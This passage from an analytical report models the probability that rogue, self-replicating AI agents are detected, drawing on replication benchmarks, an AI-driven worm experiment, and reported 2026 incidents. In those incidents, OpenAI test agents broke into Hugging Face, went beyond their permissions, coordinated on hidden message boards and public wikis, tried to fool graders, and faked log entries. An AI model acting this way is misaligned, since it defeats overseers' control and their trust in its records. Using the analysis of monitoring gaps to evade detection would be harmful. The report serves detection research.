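| 0.8 | 99% | 54% | 80 |

The last column is s/p. A more capable agent therefore faces less risk for each resource it acquires, even if defenders change nothing. In the earlier model of a growing population, the number of acquisition interactions per new agent, k, was fixed. Here k is about 1/s, so it falls as agents improve.

A more skilled agent may not be less likely to be detected overall, because it may try to acquire more. An agent with s = 0.8 that makes 200 acquisitions has about an 8 per cent chance of escaping detection, almost the same as an agent with s = 0.2 that makes 50, but it ends up with four times the resources.

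Skill helps more if failures are more noticeable than successes. Suppose nobody notices a success, but each failure has a 1.25 per cent chance of detection. At a success rate (s) of 0.2, the chance of detection per attempt (p) is still 0.01. At s = 0.8, failures are rarer and p drops to 0.0025. The chance of 50 undetected acquisitions is then 86 per cent, compared with 54 per cent if p had stayed at 0.01.

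Only the ratio of s to p matters in the formula, so halving s helps defenders as much as doubling p. Either change would lower the 54 per cent to 29 per cent. A company that repairs weaknesses in its systems therefore makes intruders easier to catch, even if its staff watch no more closely.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a more general version, in which an agent can also give up. If each attempt has probability s of success, g of giving up and p of detection, the chance of eventual success is s/(s + g + p). With s at 0.2, g at 0.1 and p at 0.01, the agent succeeds 65 per cent of the time, gives up 32 per cent of the time and is caught 3 per cent of the time. Successes outnumber detections by 20 to one, the same ratio as when the agent never gives up. Giving up and starting again elsewhere therefore doesn't reduce the agent's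 risk of detection per success, unless it gives up mainly on the hardest targets.

Bouke also distinguishes between monitors that stop an agent and monitors that only observe it. If nobody acts on an alert, the agent continues, and the formula gives only the probability that its first success comes before the first alert.

### Early tests and the problem of identity checks

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into separate skills. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), copying them to new computers and remaining on those computers. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these groups. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded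 more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at the later steps.

An agent's weakest skill can account for most of its risk of detection. Suppose replication takes four steps, and each attempt at a step carries a 1 per cent chance of detection. An agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts at every step has a 94 per cent chance of finishing before anyone detects it. If its success rate at one step is only 5 per cent, that chance falls to 79 per cent, because the step takes many more attempts.

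Some RepliBench scores also leave out failed tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task groups, but a task counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. If all the tasks in a group were equally hard, a model could reach 50 per cent by succeeding on only 6.7 per cent of tries. With p at 0.01, it would then have about one chance in a thousand of making 50 acquisitions undetected. Ten tries are reasonable for testing whether a model can do a task at all, but each failure could expose a real agent.

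The Institute tested whether agents could complete simplified versions of real tasks. It noted that a real agent would have to complete several steps in sequence while remaining undetected. Some tasks included an identity check that an agent could fail, but the pass rate doesn't measure how often a human examiner would have become suspicious.

At the start of 2026, AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing, according to tests of 2025 models. This limit may matter less now because agents have other ways to get computing power. In March 2026, io.net announced a service that lets agents rent GPUs without the usual contracts for business customers, as reported in *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026). The announcement is an advertisement, not a test. A seller that skips the contract may still check identity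 and will require payment.

Agents that break into computers don't need an identity, so they risk having an intrusion noticed rather than an application refused. Two experiments in 2026 tested this approach.

### Copying a model to another computer

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research, which also ran the honeypots described earlier, tested whether an agent could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a language model there, along with the software that lets the model act. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model.

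The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column is an illustration based on an assumed 2 per cent chance of detection for each break-in.

| Model | Runs | Servers taken over | Working copies | Break-ins per copy | Average copies before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 | 6.2 | 8 |
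| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 | 1.2 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 3.3 | 15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 | 1.8 | 29 |

Claude Opus 4 took over the server in every run but produced only two working copies. Outside the laboratory, it would have left signs of a break-in on 34 servers and gained nothing from them. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 needed about one-fifteenth as many break-ins per copy. It was no better at breaking in, so the whole improvement came from moving files and installing software. GPT models also improved: GPT-5 produced no copies in 47 runs, while GPT-5.4 produced 12 in 36.

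Some success rates are much higher when refusals are left out. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 requests, so it produced a copy in 19 per cent of the runs it attempted but only 7 per cent of all runs. The higher figure is the better estimate of s, because an agent that refuses to attack a server probably leaves no trace on it.

Nobody was trying to catch these agents, and the servers lacked intrusion detection and the other protections that a company would normally add. The paper lists signs that a defender could have looked for, including network scanning, unusual GPU use and the transfer of very large files (about 119 gigabytes for the larger Qwen model). But companies that work with AI routinely move files of that size, so such a transfer might not raise an alert on their networks.

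The faster an AI copies itself, the less useful a late detection would be. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in succession, on machines in different places, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. A single copy usually took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the paper cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a chain of agents that each took an hour could make 240 copies, if it found enough suitable servers.

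Finding suitable servers may be the hardest part. The researchers told each agent which server to attack, and that server always had a known type of weakness and enough computing power to run the model. Suppose only one server in 100 is suitable and an agent has to try them at random. Even Claude Opus 4.6's success rate of 81 per cent on suitable servers would give an s of only 0.0081 per server tried. If p, the risk of detection, were 0.01 per server, the agent would be more likely to be caught than to make a single copy. This example overstates the agent's risk, because a brief look at an unsuitable server would presumably be less risky than a full break-in, but laboratory success rates clearly overstate s in the outside world.

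### A worm that chooses its own attacks

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The model was an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

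About 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. At that rate, taking over 23 machines requires about 52 attempts, of which 29 fail. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of detection, defenders would have about a 41 per cent chance of noticing it during the week.

When an attempt on a machine failed, other copies of the worm tried that machine again later. This helped the worm spread, and Guan and colleagues count it as a strength. On a defended network it would also be a weakness, because the machines with the lowest s would receive the most attempts. A worm that gave up on these machines would reach fewer machines but make fewer failed attempts for each one it gained.

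The worm's growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as it ran out of easy targets. In the earlier model of exponential growth, the population uses the same number of agent-days of upkeep for each agent it adds, whatever its size. With linear growth, that number rises as the population grows. At three new agents a day, adding one uses about 3 agent-days when ten agents are running and 33 when a hundred are, so total exposure from upkeep grows roughly as the square of the population. But the network had only 33 machines, so the experiment can't show whether growth would stay linear with many more targets.

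The copies depended on one another to share stolen passwords, reserve targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and answer questions on infected machines that had a GPU. Guan and colleagues emphasise that the worm had no single point of failure, because surviving copies could carry on and reinfect cleaned machines. This makes the worm hard to stop, but the communication between copies probably also raises linkage. The added linkage helps investigators only if people can clean machines faster than the worm reinfects them.

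The machines kept ordinary logs, but no defensive software was running and nobody responded to what the logs contained. The researchers also gave the worm no means of hiding, to avoid helping criminals. It left consistent signs that network monitoring could look for, such as reusing the same passwords on many machines. The experiment gives no estimate of how often these signs would raise an alert. A worm built to hide would leave fewer of them, while machines on a real network would be protected and watched by people.

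The worm's slowness would also help defenders. It needed hundreds of calls to its language model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues expect this time to shrink as models and hardware improve.

### Agents that copy themselves without instructions

In both of these experiments, people designed the agents to spread. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for a range of dangers. In their original replication test, an agent manages a service on a cluster of computers and has to cope with changing demand, and one way to do so is to start more copies of itself.

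The researchers added a second test in February 2026. An automatic process regularly shuts down some running services to free up resources, and the researchers observe whether the agent responds by spreading to other machines. Like a defender, the process removes agents, but it does so on a schedule, without looking for anything suspicious, so an agent that survives has not avoided detection. In the earlier models, the process would increase the rate at which agents drop out, d, and would not affect p.

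In an earlier experiment in a similar setting, more than half of the models tried to replicate under pressure, according to Palisade's paper. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests by the end of 2025. The tasks may explain the difference, because an agent whose job is to keep a service running has an ordinary reason to start more copies. The extra copies would also look normal to an administrator, who expects their number to rise and fall with demand.

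### When people are looking for the agents

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, comes closer to addressing detection. It judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have hidden a small rogue deployment from an active investigation, but not a large one.

METR assessed what the agents could do using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used their agents. One of the challenges was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

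This pattern suggests that s can rise quickly while p stays about the same. One reason may be that agents get more feedback on whether they succeeded than on whether they were detected. For example, an agent that tries to start a server soon learns whether the server works, but it may never learn whether somebody noticed. Agents would then have far more chances to improve at acquiring resources than at avoiding attention.

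METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour. The number of cases they missed is unknown, so p can't be estimated from the ones they caught. Those cases also involve a different kind of behaviour. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished, but METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent took extreme action to gain lasting power. A monitor that often catches an agent cheating on its work might be better or worse at detecting a population that was trying to stay hidden.

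Suppose that an active investigation always finds a large deployment, but only one interaction in 10,000 triggers an investigation. Then p is 0.0001, and the chance that no investigation has begun after 5,000 interactions is still 61 per cent. To turn METR's judgement into a detection rate, somebody would have to measure how often investigations begin.

### An experiment that would measure p

Measuring the risk of detection directly would require agents that try to acquire resources in a realistic environment while defenders try to catch them. The environment would include hosting companies, email platforms and company networks, with enough honest customers to produce false alarms. The defenders would do their normal jobs without knowing when the agents were active or how many there were. If they knew a test had begun, the experiment would measure detection during an active investigation,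 not during routine monitoring.

To estimate the chance of each outcome, researchers would have to record the result of each attempt separately, and few do. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of AI agents published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 79 did not distinguish an agent that failed from one that ran out of time or attempts, and none reported everything needed for the estimate. The ratio of s to p is not enough by itself, because it doesn't show how soon either outcome is likely. In one of Bouke's examples, two agents are each as likely to finish a task properly as to break out of their limits, but the chance of each outcome is 1 per cent per attempt for the first agent and 10 per cent for the second. Within ten attempts, the first breaks out 9 per cent of the time and the second 45 per cent.

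The records would have to come from a source other than the agents. Guan and colleagues found that their worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so they checked every machine directly instead of relying on the worm's logs. A test of detection would also need the defenders' records, showing the stage each case reached and any other agents it exposed. Those records could be used to estimate linkage as well as p.

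Repeating the test with populations of one, ten and a hundred agents would show how the hazard of detection grows with population size. If a hundred agents faced ten times the hazard of ten agents, hazard would be proportional to the number of agents. If they faced 32 times the hazard, it would grow as the number of agents raised to an exponent of about 1.5. With 20 independent detections at each of those two sizes, researchers could estimate the exponent to within about 0.27. Incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion involve working defenders, but researchers cannot rerun them with a different number of agents.

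The number of attempts needed is a serious obstacle. If the probability of detection, p, were 0.001 per attempt, 20 detections would take about 20,000 attempts, whereas Palisade's entire study had a little over 1,000 runs. Defenders would also learn from each detection, so later trials would need new staff or a separate analysis of how p changed.

Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network so that other researchers can evaluate defences on it. To measure p, those researchers would need to add well-protected machines, ordinary traffic and people monitoring for signs of trouble.

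## Two incidents of 2026 in which AI agents left thousands of traces

Between May and July 2026, two groups of OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits the company had set for them, on systems that ordinary staff and volunteers looked after. One group broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The other shared test answers on an old German wiki. Neither incident was a planned experiment, but investigators have since counted and dated thousands of the agents' traces, so models of detection risk can be compared with real cases.

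### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can break into software. OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products use. It intended each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from one internal server. In May, agents in earlier training runs had discovered that they could leave notes for one another on that server, and the notes had grown into a message board.

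The table covers the case from the first warning to the day both companies understood it. It draws mainly on the account OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training runs kept using the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff at OpenAI | Agents scanning the network during an ExploitGym run | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
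| 5 July | Monitoring systems, then responders at OpenAI | A server outage, and signs that agents had taken control of the server | Staff took it offline, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July (probably) | Hugging Face | Several warning signals that belonged together | Staff cut the agents' network access |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool, then responders at OpenAI | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the ExploitGym runs |
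| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | They realised they were investigating one event |

In the invented case of the translation business, an analyst judged the activity wrongful but did not realise that an AI was responsible. OpenAI's staff made the opposite mistake on 27 June. They knew that AI agents had caused the alert and were using a message board, but did not think this was serious enough to stop the run. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the test.

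Staff responded much more strongly on 5 July, though mainly to a flaw in the server's software. They blocked the flaw, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had found it eight days earlier. On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

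### Five days in July

In the forum exchange of 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the world could easily cut rogue agents off from computing power. Two years later, METR sent them and a colleague to OpenAI for six days to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

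Hugging Face later recovered 17,613 of the attackers' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, which it replays in order in *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026). The daily counts come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the findings by the IT company noze.

| Day | Recovered actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
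| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

Many of these actions did not touch Hugging Face's systems. Staff reconstructed them from logs on an outside system that the agents had taken over and used as a base, according to the company's summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents first got into Hugging Face's production servers on 11 July.

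Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts. The system flagged the break-in by correlating several alerts, none of which had revealed the agents on its own. noze, drawing on the later timeline, gives a less flattering account in which several layers of monitoring produced signals but nobody raised their priority, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while it was happening. The two accounts are compatible if the correlation came late. The disclosure dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after staff had cut the agents off. The agents therefore probably had about two days inside, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

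By 16 July, Hugging Face had recognised that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model they used. It still wrote about an attacker who might have removed a model's safeguards or chosen a model without any. It did not yet know that the agents were acting without anyone's permission, and recognition, as defined for a rogue AI, came four days later.

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which follows a talk OpenAI gave in August, gives the date as 16 July.) The alert of 19 July was about a separate break-in at OpenAI, by OpenAI agents that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked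 Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own investigation.

Even OpenAI, which owned the computers, took longer to stop the agents than to identify them. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

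### Thousands of edits on a quiet wiki

The wiki incident began earlier but became public later. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which independent researchers published on 4 September, the agents were doing timed searches for facts on the web. OpenAI wanted them only to read websites, but they found a way to write on DSE wiki and used it to share answers. DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

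Agents made their first known attempt on 11 May, on a different public wiki, and their first successful edit to the German one on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleared it away (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). The number of edits jumped on 16 June. Three days later an agent noticed that somebody was deleting pages and began making backups.

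OpenAI-related internet addresses first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited.

Published counts of the edits differ because they cover different sites and periods. The 18,000 posts reported by collusion.wiki come from several sites. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts nearly 17,000 edits on the German wiki, so roughly 1,000 posts were probably elsewhere. Willison gives about 13,000 for the week from 16 June. All three figures are probably slightly too low, because the sites did not keep very short edits and some deleted pages are lost.

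Nobody knows how many agents took part. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 self-chosen names, but some agents may have used several names or shared a name with others.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI understood in June. The researchers believe that it discovered the message board and intervened, which would explain why the agents stopped a day after the first visit. The run might instead have ended on schedule, but then the visits would be an odd coincidence. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI therefore knew about the wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and should have disclosed it. Reuters' sources, quoted by Willison, said only that officials had learned of the wiki some weeks before September. Both accounts could be true if the people running the task found the wiki in June and senior staff heard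 about it later.

The day after the visits of 26 June, OpenAI's on-call staff found other agents using a message board and let the agents' run continue. If the staff had known about the wiki, they might have seen a pattern instead of an oddity in one test. Communication between colleagues that weekend could have mattered more than the number of edits the agents had made.

### How one discovery led to others

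The search that led to the wiki's public discovery began after the Hugging Face attack, when the researchers wondered whether other AI agents had left traces online. They asked a language model what kinds of website agents might be able to write on. Its suggestions included old wikis, and the German site runs on one of the wiki programs it named.

After the researchers published their findings, other people knew what to look for. Volunteers joined the search within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Five days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12 more affected sites. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) put the number at more than ten and credited six separate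 groups of investigators.

The traces varied widely in size. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of visitor statistics showed that agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests also contained the agents' searches for FBI crime data, which anybody could have read.

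Investigators then found more traces of the Hugging Face attack. On 11 September, the founders of Parse, a start-up, learned that agents from the wiki group had tried to use its product in June. While looking for traces of this, they found a public list of shortened web links that agents had used to store pieces of code, some of it written to explore Hugging Face's network. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes almost a million such links, from which the investigators reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code. The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face already had copies of this material and knew the agents had used link shorteners, but it had not known about the list.

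*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack became public, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had broken into real systems during testing. The traces left by OpenAI's agents did not lead to those cases. The attack may have prompted the companies to search their own records more carefully, or they may have already known and felt more pressure to speak. It is hard to tell which from outside.

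In terms of the earlier models, linkage was close to zero for the alerts inside OpenAI and high for the public recognition of 4 September. That first public recognition of the wiki activity came 103 days after the first successful edit. People found the next 12 sites within five days, roughly 250 times the earlier rate of discovery. The rate rose because more people were looking and had an example to compare with what they found, not because the agents had become more careless. Most of the agents' edits were by then more than two months old.

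### What value of p fits the Hugging Face attack?

Hugging Face detected the attack once, and staff recovered about 17,600 actions. The simplest estimate for a process that continues until the first detection is one divided by the number of actions, which suggests a detection probability, p, of about 0.00006 per action. If the actions were independent, a 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.0000014 to 0.0002, with the upper end almost 150 times the lower.

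The estimate also depends on what counts as one interaction. Each row of the table divides the same single detection by a different count.

| Unit | Number | Estimated p per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened link | Almost 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| Message or file on the board | 70,000 | 0.00001 |
| Recovered action | 17,613 | 0.00006 |
| Recovered action from 11 to 13 July | 12,699 | 0.00008 |
| Cluster of actions | 6,280 | 0.0002 |
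| Agent that joined the attack | 700 | 0.001 |
| Day | 5 | 0.2 |

The estimates per action, per day and per agent all describe the July attack equally well, but they give different forecasts. If 70 agents together made 17,613 actions in five days in a later attack, the chance of detection would be 63 per cent by the estimate per action, 67 per cent by the estimate per day, and only 10 per cent by the estimate per agent. Choosing between them would require data from several attacks with different numbers of agents.

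For an outside defender, the best of these units is probably an action that the defender could have seen. Hugging Face had no chance to detect the messages on the board, because they passed through OpenAI's server. Many of the actions on 9 and 10 July gave other companies, rather than Hugging Face, a chance to detect the agents.

Counting every agent that OpenAI launched would make p per agent much smaller still, but that average would hide a difference between agents. Most never used the board, and those that did were largely stuck on hopeless tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and this 22 per cent made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

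The records may not be fully accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully faked small parts, so that the command shown was not the one that had run. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. It isn't clear how to reconcile these findings, though falsification on that scale would hardly change the estimates of p. Reading the records was a bigger problem. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that staff recovered once they had worked out how the agents encoded them.

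### How the choice of stage changes p

Every action in Hugging Face's count left a trace, so p for that stage is 1 by construction. For an alert, p must be higher than 0.00006, or one alert in 17,613 actions, because several monitoring layers produced signals. If there were 50 alerts, an invented number, p would be about 0.003. For attribution to OpenAI, p is hard to define because no single action led to it. OpenAI staff first had to respond to an alert about a different break-in and then compare findings with the victim.

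OpenAI's account describes four signals between 26 May and 19 July, but only the last led staff to shut the tests down for good. They then linked the agents to Hugging Face within about a day, which is consistent with METR's earlier judgement, in its Frontier Risk Report, that agents could not keep a large rogue deployment hidden from an active investigation. For almost two months before then, nobody was investigating actively enough for that judgement to apply. Four signals are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the response to alerts was a bigger weakness than a lack of alerts.

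A different monitor would probably have produced a much higher p. OpenAI offers its customers a system in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, the company later ran this system on some of the agents' records, and it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. That implies a p above 0.5 per dangerous action, compared with 0.00006 for Hugging Face. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's figure is for flagging a dangerous action, while Hugging Face's is for detecting a whole attack among actions of every kind. OpenAI also knew what it was looking for, and a useful monitor would have to avoid flagging ordinary work. Even so, the gap is so large that p clearly depends on the defender at least as much as on the agents.

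On the wiki, the moderator had noticed something by 2 June. At most about 5,000 of the 18,000 posts fall outside the busiest week in June, so the agents had made fewer than 5,000 by then, and p for an alert is at least 0.0002. One public recognition in 18,000 posts gives a p of 0.00006. The Hugging Face figure is the same by coincidence. It describes paid staff responding to an attack in progress, while the wiki figure describes outside researchers who found the posts after the agents had left.

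### Where the simple model works and where it fails

Ngo's claim that agents become more detectable as they do more work holds up fairly well. About three quarters of the edits on the German wiki came in the week from 16 June, and the first visits from OpenAI's addresses came near the end of that week. Agents' heavy use of the server caused the outage of 4 July. A handful of agents would not have overloaded it, so in that case the risk of detection rose faster than the number of agents, at least near the server's limit.

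The assumption of independence fits much worse. A single visit to the wiki could reveal thousands of edits to the moderator, so the edits were not separate chances of detection. Suppose that a moderator checks a wiki on one day in ten and always notices a flood of new pages. The chance of an alert on a given day is then 10 per cent, whether agents have made 10 edits or 2,000, so p would be about 0.01 per edit in the first case and 0.00005 in the second. The real moderator cleaned up the wiki nine days after the first successful edit, and the delay probably had more to do with the moderator's habits than with the agents'.

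The day of the week seems to have affected the risk of detection at Hugging Face. The detection probably came on the Monday. If every recovered action had carried the same risk, there would have been only a 6 per cent chance of that, and a 66 per cent chance that the detection came on the Saturday or Sunday. One case can't refute a constant p, but the company's decision to page responders on any day of the week also suggests that the day mattered. If staff do not see weekend alerts until Monday, a thousand actions on Saturday and a thousand on Sunday share one chance of being noticed promptly.

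At OpenAI, the automatic alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends as well. With only three alerts, this may be chance, and staff did respond to each of them. A more likely common cause of the failures to stop the tests is that people expected agents in a hacking test to hack. Suppose that each of the three signals before the attack had a 50 per cent chance of leading staff to end the tests. If the responses were independent, all three signals would fail one time in eight, which is not very surprising. But if everyone believed that such behaviour was normal, the second and third signals would add little to the chance that staff ended the tests. We can't tell from the three failures alone which explanation is right. Some people knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it in July, which suggests that poor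 communication played a part too.

The simple model also cannot account for a discovery made after the agents have stopped. The last edits on the German wiki date from 2 July, so n did not grow after that, and the cumulative detection probability should have stayed the same. But the public learned about the agents 64 days later, when the posts were still online and the attack on Hugging Face had given people a reason to search for them. The chance of discovery therefore depends on how many traces the agents leave, how long the traces last, and how many people look for them.

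Linkage matters most for the smallest traces. At a p of 0.00006 per edit, the 30 edits on the chemistry wiki had about a 0.2 per cent chance of leading anyone to recognise the agents, but people found those edits within days of the report on the German wiki.

### How these agents differed from a rogue population

OpenAI launched these agents and supplied their computers, so they didn't have to earn money or pay bills. Their numbers rose when OpenAI started new batches of tests, as it did on 10 and 11 July. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how fast a rogue population would grow, or how many acquisition and upkeep interactions each agent would need. They do provide evidence about intrusions and unauthorised posts, which a rogue population might also carry out.

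OpenAI could also end the activity by shutting down its own machines. If a population were spread over rented and stolen computers, no single owner could shut them all down, and the last stage of detection could take far longer than the nine days between 20 July, when the activity was recognized, and the shutdown of the last version found.

The agents' openness probably raised p. Those on the wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's and wrote where anyone could read. OpenAI found that the agents in its tests had tried to deceive the automatic graders, but it saw little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Agents that wanted to avoid people's attention would presumably leave fewer obvious traces. On the other hand, OpenAI had asked the agents in its tests to hack, which made suspicious behaviour easier to excuse, and it had turned off safeguards that might have caught them.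 A hosting company has no such reason to excuse a customer who attacks its network.

Both incidents are known only because people discovered them, which biases any estimate of p from them upwards. The same bias affects estimates from the exposed secrets that Grimes studied. If the true p were one in a million, defenders would detect only about two in every 100 attacks of 17,600 actions, and an estimate based on those two would be more than 50 times too high.

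The September searches can't show how many other sites the agents used. A capture-recapture estimate would need independent searches, but most of the six sets of investigators probably started from the same report and looked for the same kinds of message. The list of links that Parse's founders found came from investigating a different product, and Hugging Face's own investigation had missed it, so we shouldn't assume that the search was complete.
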